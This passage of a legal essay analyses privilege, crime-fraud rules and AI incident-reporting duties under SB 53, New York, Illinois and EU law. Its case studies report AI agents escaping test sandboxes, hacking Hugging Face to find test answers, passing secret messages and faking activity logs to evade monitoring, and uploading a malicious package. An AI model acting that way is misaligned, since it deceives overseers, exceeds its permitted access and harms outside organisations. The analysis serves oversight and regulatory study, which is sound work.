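In June 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia applied a two-part test to such a report in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*. The test requires that litigation was a real likelihood when the company commissioned the report, and that the company would not have obtained a substantially similar report without the litigation. Capital One clearly met the first condition but failed the second.

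The old and new contracts covered essentially the same services. The bank had classed Mandiant's earlier fee as a "business critical" expense. It paid part of the later cost from its cybersecurity budget, then relabelled the payments as legal expenses. The bank also gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The court took this as further evidence that the bank needed the report for business and regulatory reasons, and ordered the bank to give the customers a copy.

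A safeguards report that a developer's own framework requires would fail the same test, because the developer would write it even without a lawsuit. An incident investigation is harder to classify. Suppose a developer's incident plan says that a particular security firm investigates whenever a model escapes from its test environment. If the general counsel hires that firm to do the same work after an escape, the Capital One ruling suggests that the firm's report will not be work product. If a separate team investigates specifically to help lawyers defend an expected claim, that team's report probably will be work product.

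The court suggested using different firms, scopes of work or teams for the two reports. Outsiders could then obtain the ordinary report while the lawyers' version stayed protected, but this gives the company a reason to put its frankest conclusions only in the lawyers' version. Capital One's security staff had written their own report on the breach, which the judge called "relatively short and somewhat conclusory".

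### Lawyers who steer research

Under the crime-fraud exception, neither protection covers communications that further a crime or fraud. A client's conversations with a lawyer about defending a past fraud can stay privileged, but the privilege does not apply if the client uses the lawyer's advice to commit or continue a fraud.

From the 1960s, American tobacco companies paid for "special projects" through the Council for Tobacco Research, which they presented to the public as an independent scientific body. Lawyers helped choose the projects and the scientists, partly to find evidence and expert witnesses for the companies' defence. In 1979, an in-house lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson proposed putting scientific reports from an affiliate under the legal department's control to strengthen a claim of privilege.

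Courts had difficulty obtaining the documents. In *Haines v. Liggett Group* in 1992, Judge H. Lee Sarokin applied the crime-fraud exception to papers about the special projects. An appeals court set his order aside because he had used evidence from outside the record and had not given the companies a proper hearing. It also removed him from the case. In 1998 a Minnesota judge ordered the companies to hand over about 39,000 documents under the exception, and the US Supreme Court refused to intervene. In 2006, ruling in the federal government's racketeering case, Judge Gladys Kessler concluded that the companies had deceived the public for decades and that their lawyers had been central to the scheme.

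The Meta case is less clear. The District of Columbia sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, over harm to teenagers. Four documents from 2022 and 2023 contained messages in which Meta's researchers discussed its lawyers' advice. Other lawsuits over the same harm were already under way.

In October 2025, in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge Williams ordered Meta to produce four documents. According to her order, two relayed advice to remove research showing that Meta knew of teenagers' vulnerability, because government investigators could use it. Another described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research, and the last concerned changes to a presentation for executives. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used legal advice to "obfuscate its potential liability", but expressly did not decide whether it had committed a crime, fraud or other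 misconduct. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026. Within ten days, two California courts had reviewed the same four documents and rejected the crime-fraud argument. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains the federal court's reasoning. Advice to destroy evidence, or to alter it irreversibly, could lose the privilege. But Meta had confirmed that it still held versions from before and after the lawyers' advice, so the plaintiffs could compare them. The court ordered Meta to produce those versions and allowed the plaintiffs to raise the argument again if the earlier ones turned out not to exist.

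In May, the federal judge in California rejected another attempt by state attorneys general to overcome Meta's privilege claims, but he made Meta produce more versions of the presentation (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026). In July, the District of Columbia's highest court declined to overturn Williams's orders, saying it could step in at that stage only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion (MLex, *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential*, 2026). The same messages are therefore privileged in California but not in Washington.

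Business groups have a fair objection to Williams's wording. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) points out that lawyers routinely tell staff not to present one person's guess as the company's conclusion and not to write "this is negligence" in an email. Such advice makes a company's liability harder to prove, but it is hardly misconduct. Asking whether anyone destroyed or hid evidence gives lawyers a clearer test.

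That line does little about research that never happens. An earlier draft will show that evaluators deleted a paragraph about a model's ability to sabotage safety work on a lawyer's advice, but no such draft will exist if the lawyer persuaded them not to test for sabotage. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, the California state court held that advice about the direction of future research stays privileged as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. Opponents may still point out that a test is missing. This helps them most when the framework promised the test, because they can then prove a breach without seeing the legal advice.

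### A memo recommending against release

The main argument for privilege, as for the duty of confidentiality, is that it encourages people to speak candidly. The U.S. Supreme Court added in *Upjohn* that companies must be able to predict which conversations the privilege covers, because an uncertain privilege "is little better than no privilege at all". Valukas's report on General Motors' ignition switch supports the argument about candour. It found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any.

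The argument against privilege is that it can hide what a company knew from the people best placed to hold it responsible. The lower court in *Upjohn* feared that a broad privilege would create a "zone of silence" and encourage senior managers to ignore unpleasant facts. In 1992, the Ninth Circuit also doubted that companies needed privilege to be candid, and refused a cruise ship operator's request for a special privilege for routine safety reviews. It reasoned partly that companies already have good reason to carry out such reviews because they want to avoid accidents and the lawsuits that follow.

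Suppose an evaluator tests a monitor meant to catch a model sabotaging its users' work. The monitor misses 30 of 400 attempts (7.5 percent), and the evaluator writes a memo recommending against releasing the model. The chief executive releases it anyway, the model causes serious damage, and the state sues. Whether the state can obtain the memo depends mostly on why the evaluator wrote it.

| Document | Likely protection | What the state can still get |
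|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's recommendation to the safety panel, with a copy to a lawyer | None | The whole memo |
| Evaluator's answer to a lawyer who asked whether release would break the framework | Attorney-client privilege | The 30 misses, the test logs and the evaluator's testimony about them |
| Lawyer's advice to the chief executive that release would be unlawful | Attorney-client privilege | The facts behind the advice, and usually who received it and when |
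| Report for lawyers after the damage, when a lawsuit is likely | Work product and probably privilege, unless the company would have commissioned it anyway | The facts, from logs and witnesses |

In the second row, privilege weakens the state's case. The state can prove that the monitor missed 30 attempts, but the company can reply that a 7.5 percent miss rate seemed acceptable. The withheld memo would show that the person who understood the test best had disagreed. But without privilege, the evaluator might have been too frightened to write such a blunt answer, and the lawyer would have had less to take to the board.

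The candour argument is convincing for the lawyer's advice in the third row. It is much weaker for the first memo, because the company needs a written recommendation to make the decision, and a developer that follows its own framework cannot stop producing one. A sensible practice is to keep the documents separate, sending the safety recommendation to the people who decide and the legal questions to counsel. Evaluators should know from the start that outsiders may read the recommendation. Some will soften their language as a result, so the panel should ask them for a plain answer on whether to release the model, and should record that answer.

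Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough safety documentation reduces responsible developers' liability. This is plausible if a company followed the evaluator's advice, since it would want to show the memo to a court. A company that overruled the evaluator would want to withhold the memo.

A company that wants to rely on its lawyers' advice in court has to reveal that advice. Stein (2026) applied this rule to OpenAI in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. OpenAI had deleted two datasets of pirated books in 2022. Its lawyers first told the authors suing OpenAI that it had deleted the datasets because it no longer used them, but OpenAI later claimed privilege over the reasons. Judge Stein upheld the privilege because mentioning "non-use" had revealed no legal advice and merely denying wilful infringement did not put OpenAI's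 beliefs at issue. But OpenAI had to give up arguing that it had believed in good faith that its conduct was lawful.

A developer that claims the good-faith exception in California's SB 53 by relying on its lawyers' reading of an ambiguous framework would probably have to disclose their advice, including any warning that the stricter reading was more likely to be right.

### Disclosure to auditors and regulators

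A company usually waives, or loses, attorney-client privilege over a communication if it voluntarily shows the communication to an outsider. Work-product protection generally survives disclosure unless the document goes to an adversary or is likely to reach one.

Sharing legal advice with an external auditor is therefore risky, though sharing work product is safer. FirstEnergy gave its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, thousands of documents but withheld privileged ones. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit found no waiver and added that the auditor was not an adversary, since it owed the company confidentiality. The court also held that a company can disclose an investigation's conclusions without waiving privilege over the lawyers' analysis. A developer could similarly tell its auditor that counsel had found two breaches of the framework, and supply the test records, without sharing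 counsel's memo.

Sharing privileged documents with regulators is riskier because they may sue. Most federal appeals courts do not let a company show a privileged document to a regulator and then withhold it from private plaintiffs. Under an evidence rule adopted in 2008, a company that discloses privileged material to a federal agency usually loses protection only for what it disclosed, not for everything on the subject. But under the new AI laws, developers mostly report to state agencies.

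Congress lets banks give privileged material to their supervisors without waiving the privilege against anyone else. The Illinois AI act has no such provision, so a developer's lawyer has good reason to advise against sharing a candid legal memo even with a regulator the company trusts.

In competition investigations, the European Union's highest court has refused to protect communications with in-house lawyers, and the protection for outside counsel covers only lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area. If the courts apply the same rules to the AI Act, the European Commission may be able to demand an American general counsel's memo that would be privileged in California.

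### Laws that protect candid reports

Legislators can protect safety reports without putting lawyers in charge of them. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, American hospitals can send analyses of errors and near misses to patient safety organisations. These analyses are privileged in state and federal courts, with narrow exceptions, including one for some criminal cases. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record, so an injured patient can still find out what happened but usually cannot get the hospital's analysis of why.

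Hospitals have tried to extend this protection to records of harmful incidents that state law requires them to keep. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court held that such records do not become protected when a hospital puts them into its reporting system. An AI law would need the same limit, or developers could send their mandatory safeguards reports to a protected body and then refuse to produce them.

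Aviation rules mainly protect the person who reports a safety problem. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can describe mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may not use these reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. Airlines run their own voluntary reporting programmes, and federal law restricts the FAA from publishing what they submit. Courts have disagreed about whether crash victims can obtain the airline reports in a lawsuit, and in 2008 a federal court in Kentucky refused to recognise a privilege for these reports.

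Both systems pass the warning to people outside the organisation who can learn from it. Attorney-client privilege encourages candour but does not spread the warning. If one developer finds that its monitor misses one kind of sabotage and tells only its lawyers, another developer may learn of the problem only through an accident of its own. A protected reporting system for AI could share the analysis of such near misses while leaving test results and logs available to courts.

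### Illinois auditors' access to privileged documents

The Illinois General Assembly's act gives a large developer's outside auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the yearly audits, which start in 2028. The act does not specify whether these materials include privileged documents.

An auditor could argue that "all" includes privileged documents. The auditor must explain any material deviation from the act's requirements and the rationale for it, which may be recorded only in a lawyer's memo. The act lets developers impose security measures, such as on-site reading and bans on copying, but none of the listed measures allows a developer to withhold documents. The act also doesn't list privilege as a ground for redacting published documents, although developers may redact what they must to comply with other laws.

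The developer has the better argument. Courts do not normally assume that legislators have abolished a privilege without saying so. In *Upjohn*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the tax authority's broad power to demand documents remained subject to the traditional privileges, because nothing in the statute suggested otherwise. The Illinois act also states that it does not limit rights under existing law. No court appears to have ruled on the question, but a developer is likely to withhold its lawyers' advice from an auditor and would probably win if the dispute reached a judge.

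However, the privilege itself may be narrower in Illinois, where courts still use the control-group test that the U.S. Supreme Court rejected. An evaluator who only supplies test results to a lawyer would probably fall outside the control group, so the evaluator's memo might not be privileged. But the group could include a senior adviser whose opinion normally decides the matter. A developer based in San Francisco would argue that California's broader privilege applies because its staff wrote the memo there.

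The auditor can avoid much of this dispute by asking for test logs, safeguards reports, recommendations to the safety panel and records of who approved a release. These documents are mostly not privileged, and they are what an auditor needs to check whether the developer followed its framework. If the developer's only explanation for skipping a required test is in a privileged memo, the auditor can ask for a separate written explanation. If the developer refuses, the auditor can report the deviation as unexplained.

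## Reporting to regulators

A developer can usually withhold its lawyers' advice from a regulator, but it must report certain incidents even if nobody asks. The American state laws and the European Union's AI Act place this duty on the company that develops the model, so a lawyer, evaluator or compliance officer who thinks the company should have reported an incident has no duty under these laws to tell the regulator.

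As with false statements, the American state laws penalise only the company, and only if it is a large developer. Individuals can still face penalties under other laws. For example, a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, for hiding a data breach from a federal regulator.

### From alert to report

When something goes wrong with a model, the company's reviewers have to classify the event, work out when the reporting period began, draft a report and get it approved.

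To classify an incident, engineers usually first establish which model was involved, what it did, whether anyone was hurt and whether the model hid anything. A lawyer then compares these facts with each law's definition of a reportable incident, because the same incident may be reportable under EU law but not California law. A careful reviewer records the reasons even when concluding that the incident is not reportable. The good-faith exception in California's SB 53 covers a developer's statements but not a failure to report, so a sincere mistake in classification can still be a violation.

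A compliance officer needs a record of who learned what about an incident, and when, to establish when the reporting deadline started running. The drafter of the report has to state facts without including legal advice, since giving privileged material to a state agency may waive the privilege. The American forms also require the company to explain why the incident qualifies, which is awkward for lawyers because it puts the company's own legal conclusion in writing.

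None of the state laws specifies who must approve the report. If the general counsel, the chief executive and a board committee all have to agree, a 72-hour deadline may pass before they do. All three states let a developer amend a report, so a sensible company would authorise one compliance officer to file on time with the facts available.

The table compares the rules. California's rules come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and New York's rules come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). The Illinois column follows the text the state Senate passed. Illinois has since enacted its law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The last column summarises the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and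 Google have signed.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Discovering a critical safety incident | Determining that one occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred | Becoming aware of the model's involvement in a serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
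| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same as California | Same as California | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
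| Content | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Same as California | Same as California | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, model involved, response; later, the root cause |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; the state may pass reports to other authorities | Same as California | Same as California | Officials must protect confidential information under the AI Act |
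| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | None under the Code itself; under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's reporting duty starts with the rest of its law in January 2027. The Illinois text postpones the duty to publish a framework until 2028 but sets no separate start date for incident reports. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets New York's office add reporting requirements by regulation, including for information after an incident, so the office could ask for a fuller account than the short description without new legislation.

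The 24-hour rule applies only when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the event must already be on the statutory list. If a model has a dangerous fault but has not yet hurt anyone or deceived its developer, the rule may not apply, even if the risk of death is imminent. A company that knew of such a danger would have other good reasons to call the police, including the lawsuits that would follow if it did not.

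### Discovery and reasonable belief

California's SB 53 counts the reporting period from "discovering" an incident but does not define "discovering". In Illinois, the period starts when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident occurred. The Illinois test is objective, so the period can start before anyone at the company has concluded that an incident occurred.

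Suppose a model is doing ordinary programming work inside a company in March 2027. On Monday the 1st, an automated alarm reports a gap in the model's activity logs. At noon on Thursday the 4th, an engineer finds that the model deleted the missing entries to hide an attempt to break into a power company's network. On Friday the 12th, the company's incident committee meets and concludes that this was a critical safety incident.

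Monday's alarm alone probably does not support a reasonable belief, because a faulty disk could also cause a gap. Thursday's finding probably does. The New York report would then be due at noon on Sunday the 7th, five days before the committee meets. In California, the report is due on 19 March if the engineer discovered the incident, and on 27 March if nobody discovered it until the committee reached its conclusion.

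New York's text also mentions a "determination" that an incident occurred, and joins the two triggers with "or". A developer might argue that the "or" lets it choose the later trigger, but this reading is weak because the earlier trigger would then never matter. A company that has determined that an incident occurred will already have had facts supporting a reasonable belief.

California's attorney general could argue for a similar test under SB 53. In lawsuits over injuries, California courts treat people as having discovered a wrong once they suspect it or should. The California Legislature directed courts to construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. A developer could reply that the rule for injury claims has a different purpose, and that New York and Illinois used different wording when they wanted the reporting period to start earlier. No court appears to have decided the point.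 The safer practice is to count from the engineer's finding, since courts generally attribute to a company what its staff learn in their work.

Neither test makes a company look for incidents. A developer that does not monitor its models learns no facts and discovers nothing, so its reporting deadline never starts. A large developer must describe in its framework how it identifies critical safety incidents and must do what the framework describes, but it writes the framework itself.

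In August 2026, OpenAI proposed amending California's SB 53 to require that models be monitored during training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

### The four categories of critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. The New York version is in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026).

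| Category | What must happen | Must someone be hurt? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Yes, or property must suffer damage |
| Loss of control | The developer or user loses control of a frontier model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
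| Deception | The model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk; tests designed to elicit this behaviour do not count | No |

The weights category leaves out most thefts because it covers only those that lead to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied all the weights of an unreleased model, it could use the model for months before the developer had to report the theft under this category.

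California's legislators chose to limit some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the September 2025 amendments. They do not seem to have made this change throughout SB 53. The part that protects employees has its own definition of a critical safety incident, under which unauthorised access to weights also counts if it results in property damage. An employee's job can therefore involve incidents that the company has no duty to report.

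Catastrophic harm is harder to interpret. The definition of catastrophic risk sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. It also requires that the model do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evade its developer's or user's control.

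Suppose a model attacks a company's computers on its own and causes $40 million in damage. On a strict reading, no catastrophic risk has materialised, because the damage is far below $1 billion. On a looser reading, the risk materialised when the model carried out an attack that could have caused $1 billion in damage, and any resulting harm is reportable. The strict reading fits the wording better, since the definition depends on scale. But it makes this category nearly useless as a warning, because a state would hardly need a company's report to learn of more than 50 deaths.

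The laws do not define loss of control, but its exact meaning usually doesn't matter because that category also requires death or injury. Deception is the only category that clearly covers near misses. The model must deceive its developer, so tricking a customer or another company is not enough. The deception must also be aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

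### OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested these definitions within seven months of SB 53 taking effect. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service that could reach public software libraries, and used it to move between machines until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials, because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to their test.

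Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

The event resembles the kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, since the models evaded OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack that nobody had ordered. However, there are no known deaths or injuries, which rules out the weights and loss-of-control categories, and the known damage is far below $1 billion. If the intrusion had disabled a hospital's software and a patient had died, OpenAI would probably have had to report a loss of control.

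Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. This is probably right for the three categories that require harm, but it is less clear for deception.

An investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, published in late August, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Developers use such logs to monitor their models, so faking them looks like an attempt to deceive the developers.

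OpenAI could argue that the exclusion for evaluations applies. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and the exclusion applies to no other category of incident. KQED describes the exclusion more broadly, as expressly covering the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, but it could reply that hackers routinely cover their tracks, so a hacking test is also likely to elicit false logs. That argument is plausible if the models thought the logs belonged to their target, but less so if they knew the logs were OpenAI's.

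OpenAI has a better defence on the remaining condition, which requires the state to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fact that hundreds of agents cooperated, falsified records and attacked a real company is some evidence of such a risk. But the agents were looking for test answers, and what they did falls far short of an attack that kills 50 people.

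On this analysis, which no court has tested, the break-in alone was probably not reportable, but the faked logs arguably bring the incident under the deception category. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings. A later statement from the Office of Emergency Services, also quoted by Mission Local, did not address the logs and said only that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A finding like the one about the logs can start a reporting deadline weeks after the event, so a compliance officer should reopen a classification when new facts arrive.

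If the incident was reportable, the deadline would have depended on what OpenAI knew and when. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but the outside investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. They had also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI investigated the problem. OpenAI had discovered the break-in by 21 July, when it published its disclosure, and 15 days from that date would have ended on 5 August. A deadline based on reasonable belief could have ended much earlier, but nobody outside the company can calculate it without knowing what staff found and when.

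### Anthropic's four cases

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. By 9 September, it had disclosed four cases. Its September assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

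These cases fit the American list even less well than OpenAI's. None is reported to have killed or injured anyone or caused catastrophic damage. Anthropic also found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, so the deception category appears not to apply. However, Anthropic's own duty to report depends on that finding, which does not cover a separate incident that UK government testers reported.

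The answer could have been different if a hospital had installed the malicious package and patients had been hurt. Anthropic would then have had a strong reason to report a loss of control, though it could have argued that the model was still carrying out its assigned task. The law would have required nothing of Anthropic at the time of the upload, when a warning could have done the most good, and might have required a report only after someone was injured.

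Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered OpenAI's break-in. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours when, among other things, a model acted on its own in a way nobody had requested, demonstrably increasing the risk of critical harm. It would not have required an injury, although a developer could have disputed the increase in risk.

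Reporting every escape also has a drawback, because an agency that received a report on each of OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control might overlook an important one. A compromise would be to require a report whenever a model enters an outside organisation's systems without permission. This rule would cover the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's cases without requiring anyone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, also concludes that California needs to ensure developers report enough information about serious incidents.

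### Summaries of risk from internal use

California can still learn of an event that does not qualify as a critical safety incident through the summaries that large developers must send to its Office of Emergency Services. These summaries cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally and are due every three months by default. A developer may set another reasonable schedule by informing the office in writing. In New York, the state office must agree to a different schedule, and the Illinois text also provides for the state agency's agreement.

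These summaries may be more useful than incident reports for models used only inside the company. An assessment can describe several small failures that together suggest a growing danger, even if none was reportable. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, an honest assessment of OpenAI's internal use would have to address whether its models can get out of their test environment again.

The duty has gaps. It covers a summary of "any assessment", so a company does not have to send the assessment itself, and a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. That company would probably be breaching its framework, though, which must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use. The laws also do not define internal use. A developer could argue that testing a model is different from using it, but the framework must cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and developers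 are likely to see this first in tests.

An evaluator should check that the summary sent to the regulator reflects the assessment's uncertainty and its worst findings, since a regulator who gets two pages cannot see what the author left out. A lawyer should check that the summary does not contradict what the company has published. If it describes frequent escapes and the company has publicly claimed constant oversight, the summary would be damaging evidence in a case about false statements.

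According to the California State Assembly, the bill would originally have required developers to publicly disclose risk assessments for internal models, but the September 2025 amendments replaced this with confidential summaries. Confidentiality may make developers more candid with the state, but it leaves state staff as the only outside check on the summaries' quality.

### What the companies and California have disclosed

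Little is public about what the companies told regulators. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its own role on 21 July, according to the California State Assembly's background paper for the August hearing, which gives the latter date. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but the account does not give dates or name an agency. OpenAI later told the attorney general's office how many losses of control it had counted.

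Anthropic's public disclosures began on 30 July. It does not appear to have said whether or when it sent California a report about its cases. The agenda for the California State Assembly's 10 August hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), listed both companies and the Office of Emergency Services. Legislators could therefore question all three in public, but a presentation at a hearing does not replace a report if the law requires one.

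Since reports are confidential, either company may have filed one without the public knowing. Developers can submit incident reports and internal-use summaries through Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, and members of the public can also report incidents there. Hugging Face could have used it too. The page does not list the number of reports received.

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. The office must produce annual reports on critical safety incidents beginning on 1 January 2027. These will contain only anonymised and combined information about incidents it has reviewed. Its report may leave out the Hugging Face attack, the best-known AI incident of the year, if the office still considers it outside the definition of a critical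 safety incident.

A company that voluntarily reports a doubtful case also risks having the report made public. California exempts "a report of a critical safety incident" from public-records requests. If the event was not a critical safety incident, a journalist could argue that the exemption does not cover the report. Another exemption, such as one for trade secrets, might apply, but a cautious lawyer may still advise against filing. Legislators could fix this by protecting any report that a developer makes in good faith, whether or not the incident turns out to qualify.

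### The European definition

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

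One injured person or one badly damaged company can therefore be enough, with no threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion. A break-in without such effects is a difficult case. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, and KQED wrote in July that it was unclear whether the models had taken customers' data. If the models had read Europeans' personal data, the Commission could argue that the attack led to a breach of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Otherwise it would need evidence of serious harm to property.

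The Code of Practice provides a stronger argument for reporting. It sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches and expressly includes cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights. A developer could reply that the Code only sets deadlines for events that already meet the AI Act's definition. But on that reading the five-day deadline would add little, because a breach that had caused one of the listed harms would usually fall under another deadline.

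On the more natural reading, the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Code, and so were Anthropic's cases if the intrusions were serious. OpenAI knew of its models' involvement by 21 July at the latest, so its first report would have been due by 26 July. The Code then calls for updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Neither company appears to have published such a report or said when it filed one. The conclusion that these incidents were reportable is again analysis, since neither the Commission nor a court has published a ruling on them.

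A European lawyer would also have to consider an earlier incident. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to an incident in May in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. Because the website was German, an effect in the EU would be easier to show, but the developer would still have to establish how serious the harm was.

### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

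By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to a Euronews report cited in The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*. On 4 December, according to Reuters, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. An investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

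The companies' lawyers may not need to dispute the definition of a serious incident. The Next Web reports that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the AI Act. The Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The models broke out during tests, so on this argument OpenAI and Anthropic did not owe the Commission a report or an explanation.

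The argument is strongest for a model the company has never released. OpenAI described one of the models in the Hugging Face attack as a pre-release model, but did not describe GPT-5.6 Sol that way. The wording of the exemption does not obviously cover later tests of a model that was already on the European market. A reviewer should therefore first establish each model's release status on the day of the incident.

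The Commission could make two arguments that the Act applies even to unreleased models. The first is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were a real-world environment. However, the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which is a poor description of an accidental escape. The second argument is stronger. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its release and use, and it would be odd to impose that duty and then exempt the stage at which the risks arise. A developer could answer that the duty begins only with release and then applies retrospectively to how the company built the model.

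OpenAI could object to a fine for missing the deadline for a first report on the Hugging Face attack, because the attack and the likely deadline both came before the Commission's power to fine developers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining conduct that continued into August, such as inadequate containment or failure to file follow-up reports.

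## Compliance officers and internal auditors

In a lawsuit, outsiders can usually obtain a compliance officer's memo about a skipped safety test, because the memo is not legal advice. Compliance officers also lack a lawyer's duty of professional secrecy. Their employment contracts normally forbid them to disclose company information, but they cannot lose a licence for doing so, because the job does not require one.

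Internal auditors do not need a licence either. Many hold the Certified Internal Auditor qualification, but it is optional, as Schuett notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). The Institute of Internal Auditors, the professional body that awards the qualification, can revoke it if the holder breaks the institute's code of ethics, but that person can keep working as an internal auditor.

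Compliance officers and internal auditors differ mainly in how close they are to the decision. A compliance officer turns legal rules into procedures, trains staff and checks a release while there is still time to fix it. An internal auditor later tests whether the procedures, including the compliance officer's own, worked as managers believed they did. The auditor stays out of the earlier work because someone who designed the release checklist could not credibly report on whether it works.

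Compliance officers and internal auditors have no professional code backed by a licence, so their duties come from their contracts, company law and particular statutes. US law, for example, requires banks to appoint a compliance officer for money laundering rules, who can be personally liable. In 2017 Thomas Haider, the former chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram, agreed to pay $250,000 and to stay out of compliance work at such companies for three years, after the US Treasury accused him of failing to stop fraud and to report suspicious transactions.

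California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their internal governance practices in their frameworks, but it does not require them to employ a compliance officer or an internal auditor. A frontier developer therefore mostly decides for itself what duties and powers its chief compliance officer has.

### Three lines and one release

Most listed companies, and banks in particular, divide this work under the three lines model. The people who build and sell a product are responsible for managing its risks. Specialists, such as risk and compliance staff, help and challenge them. Internal auditors test the work of both groups and report to the board.

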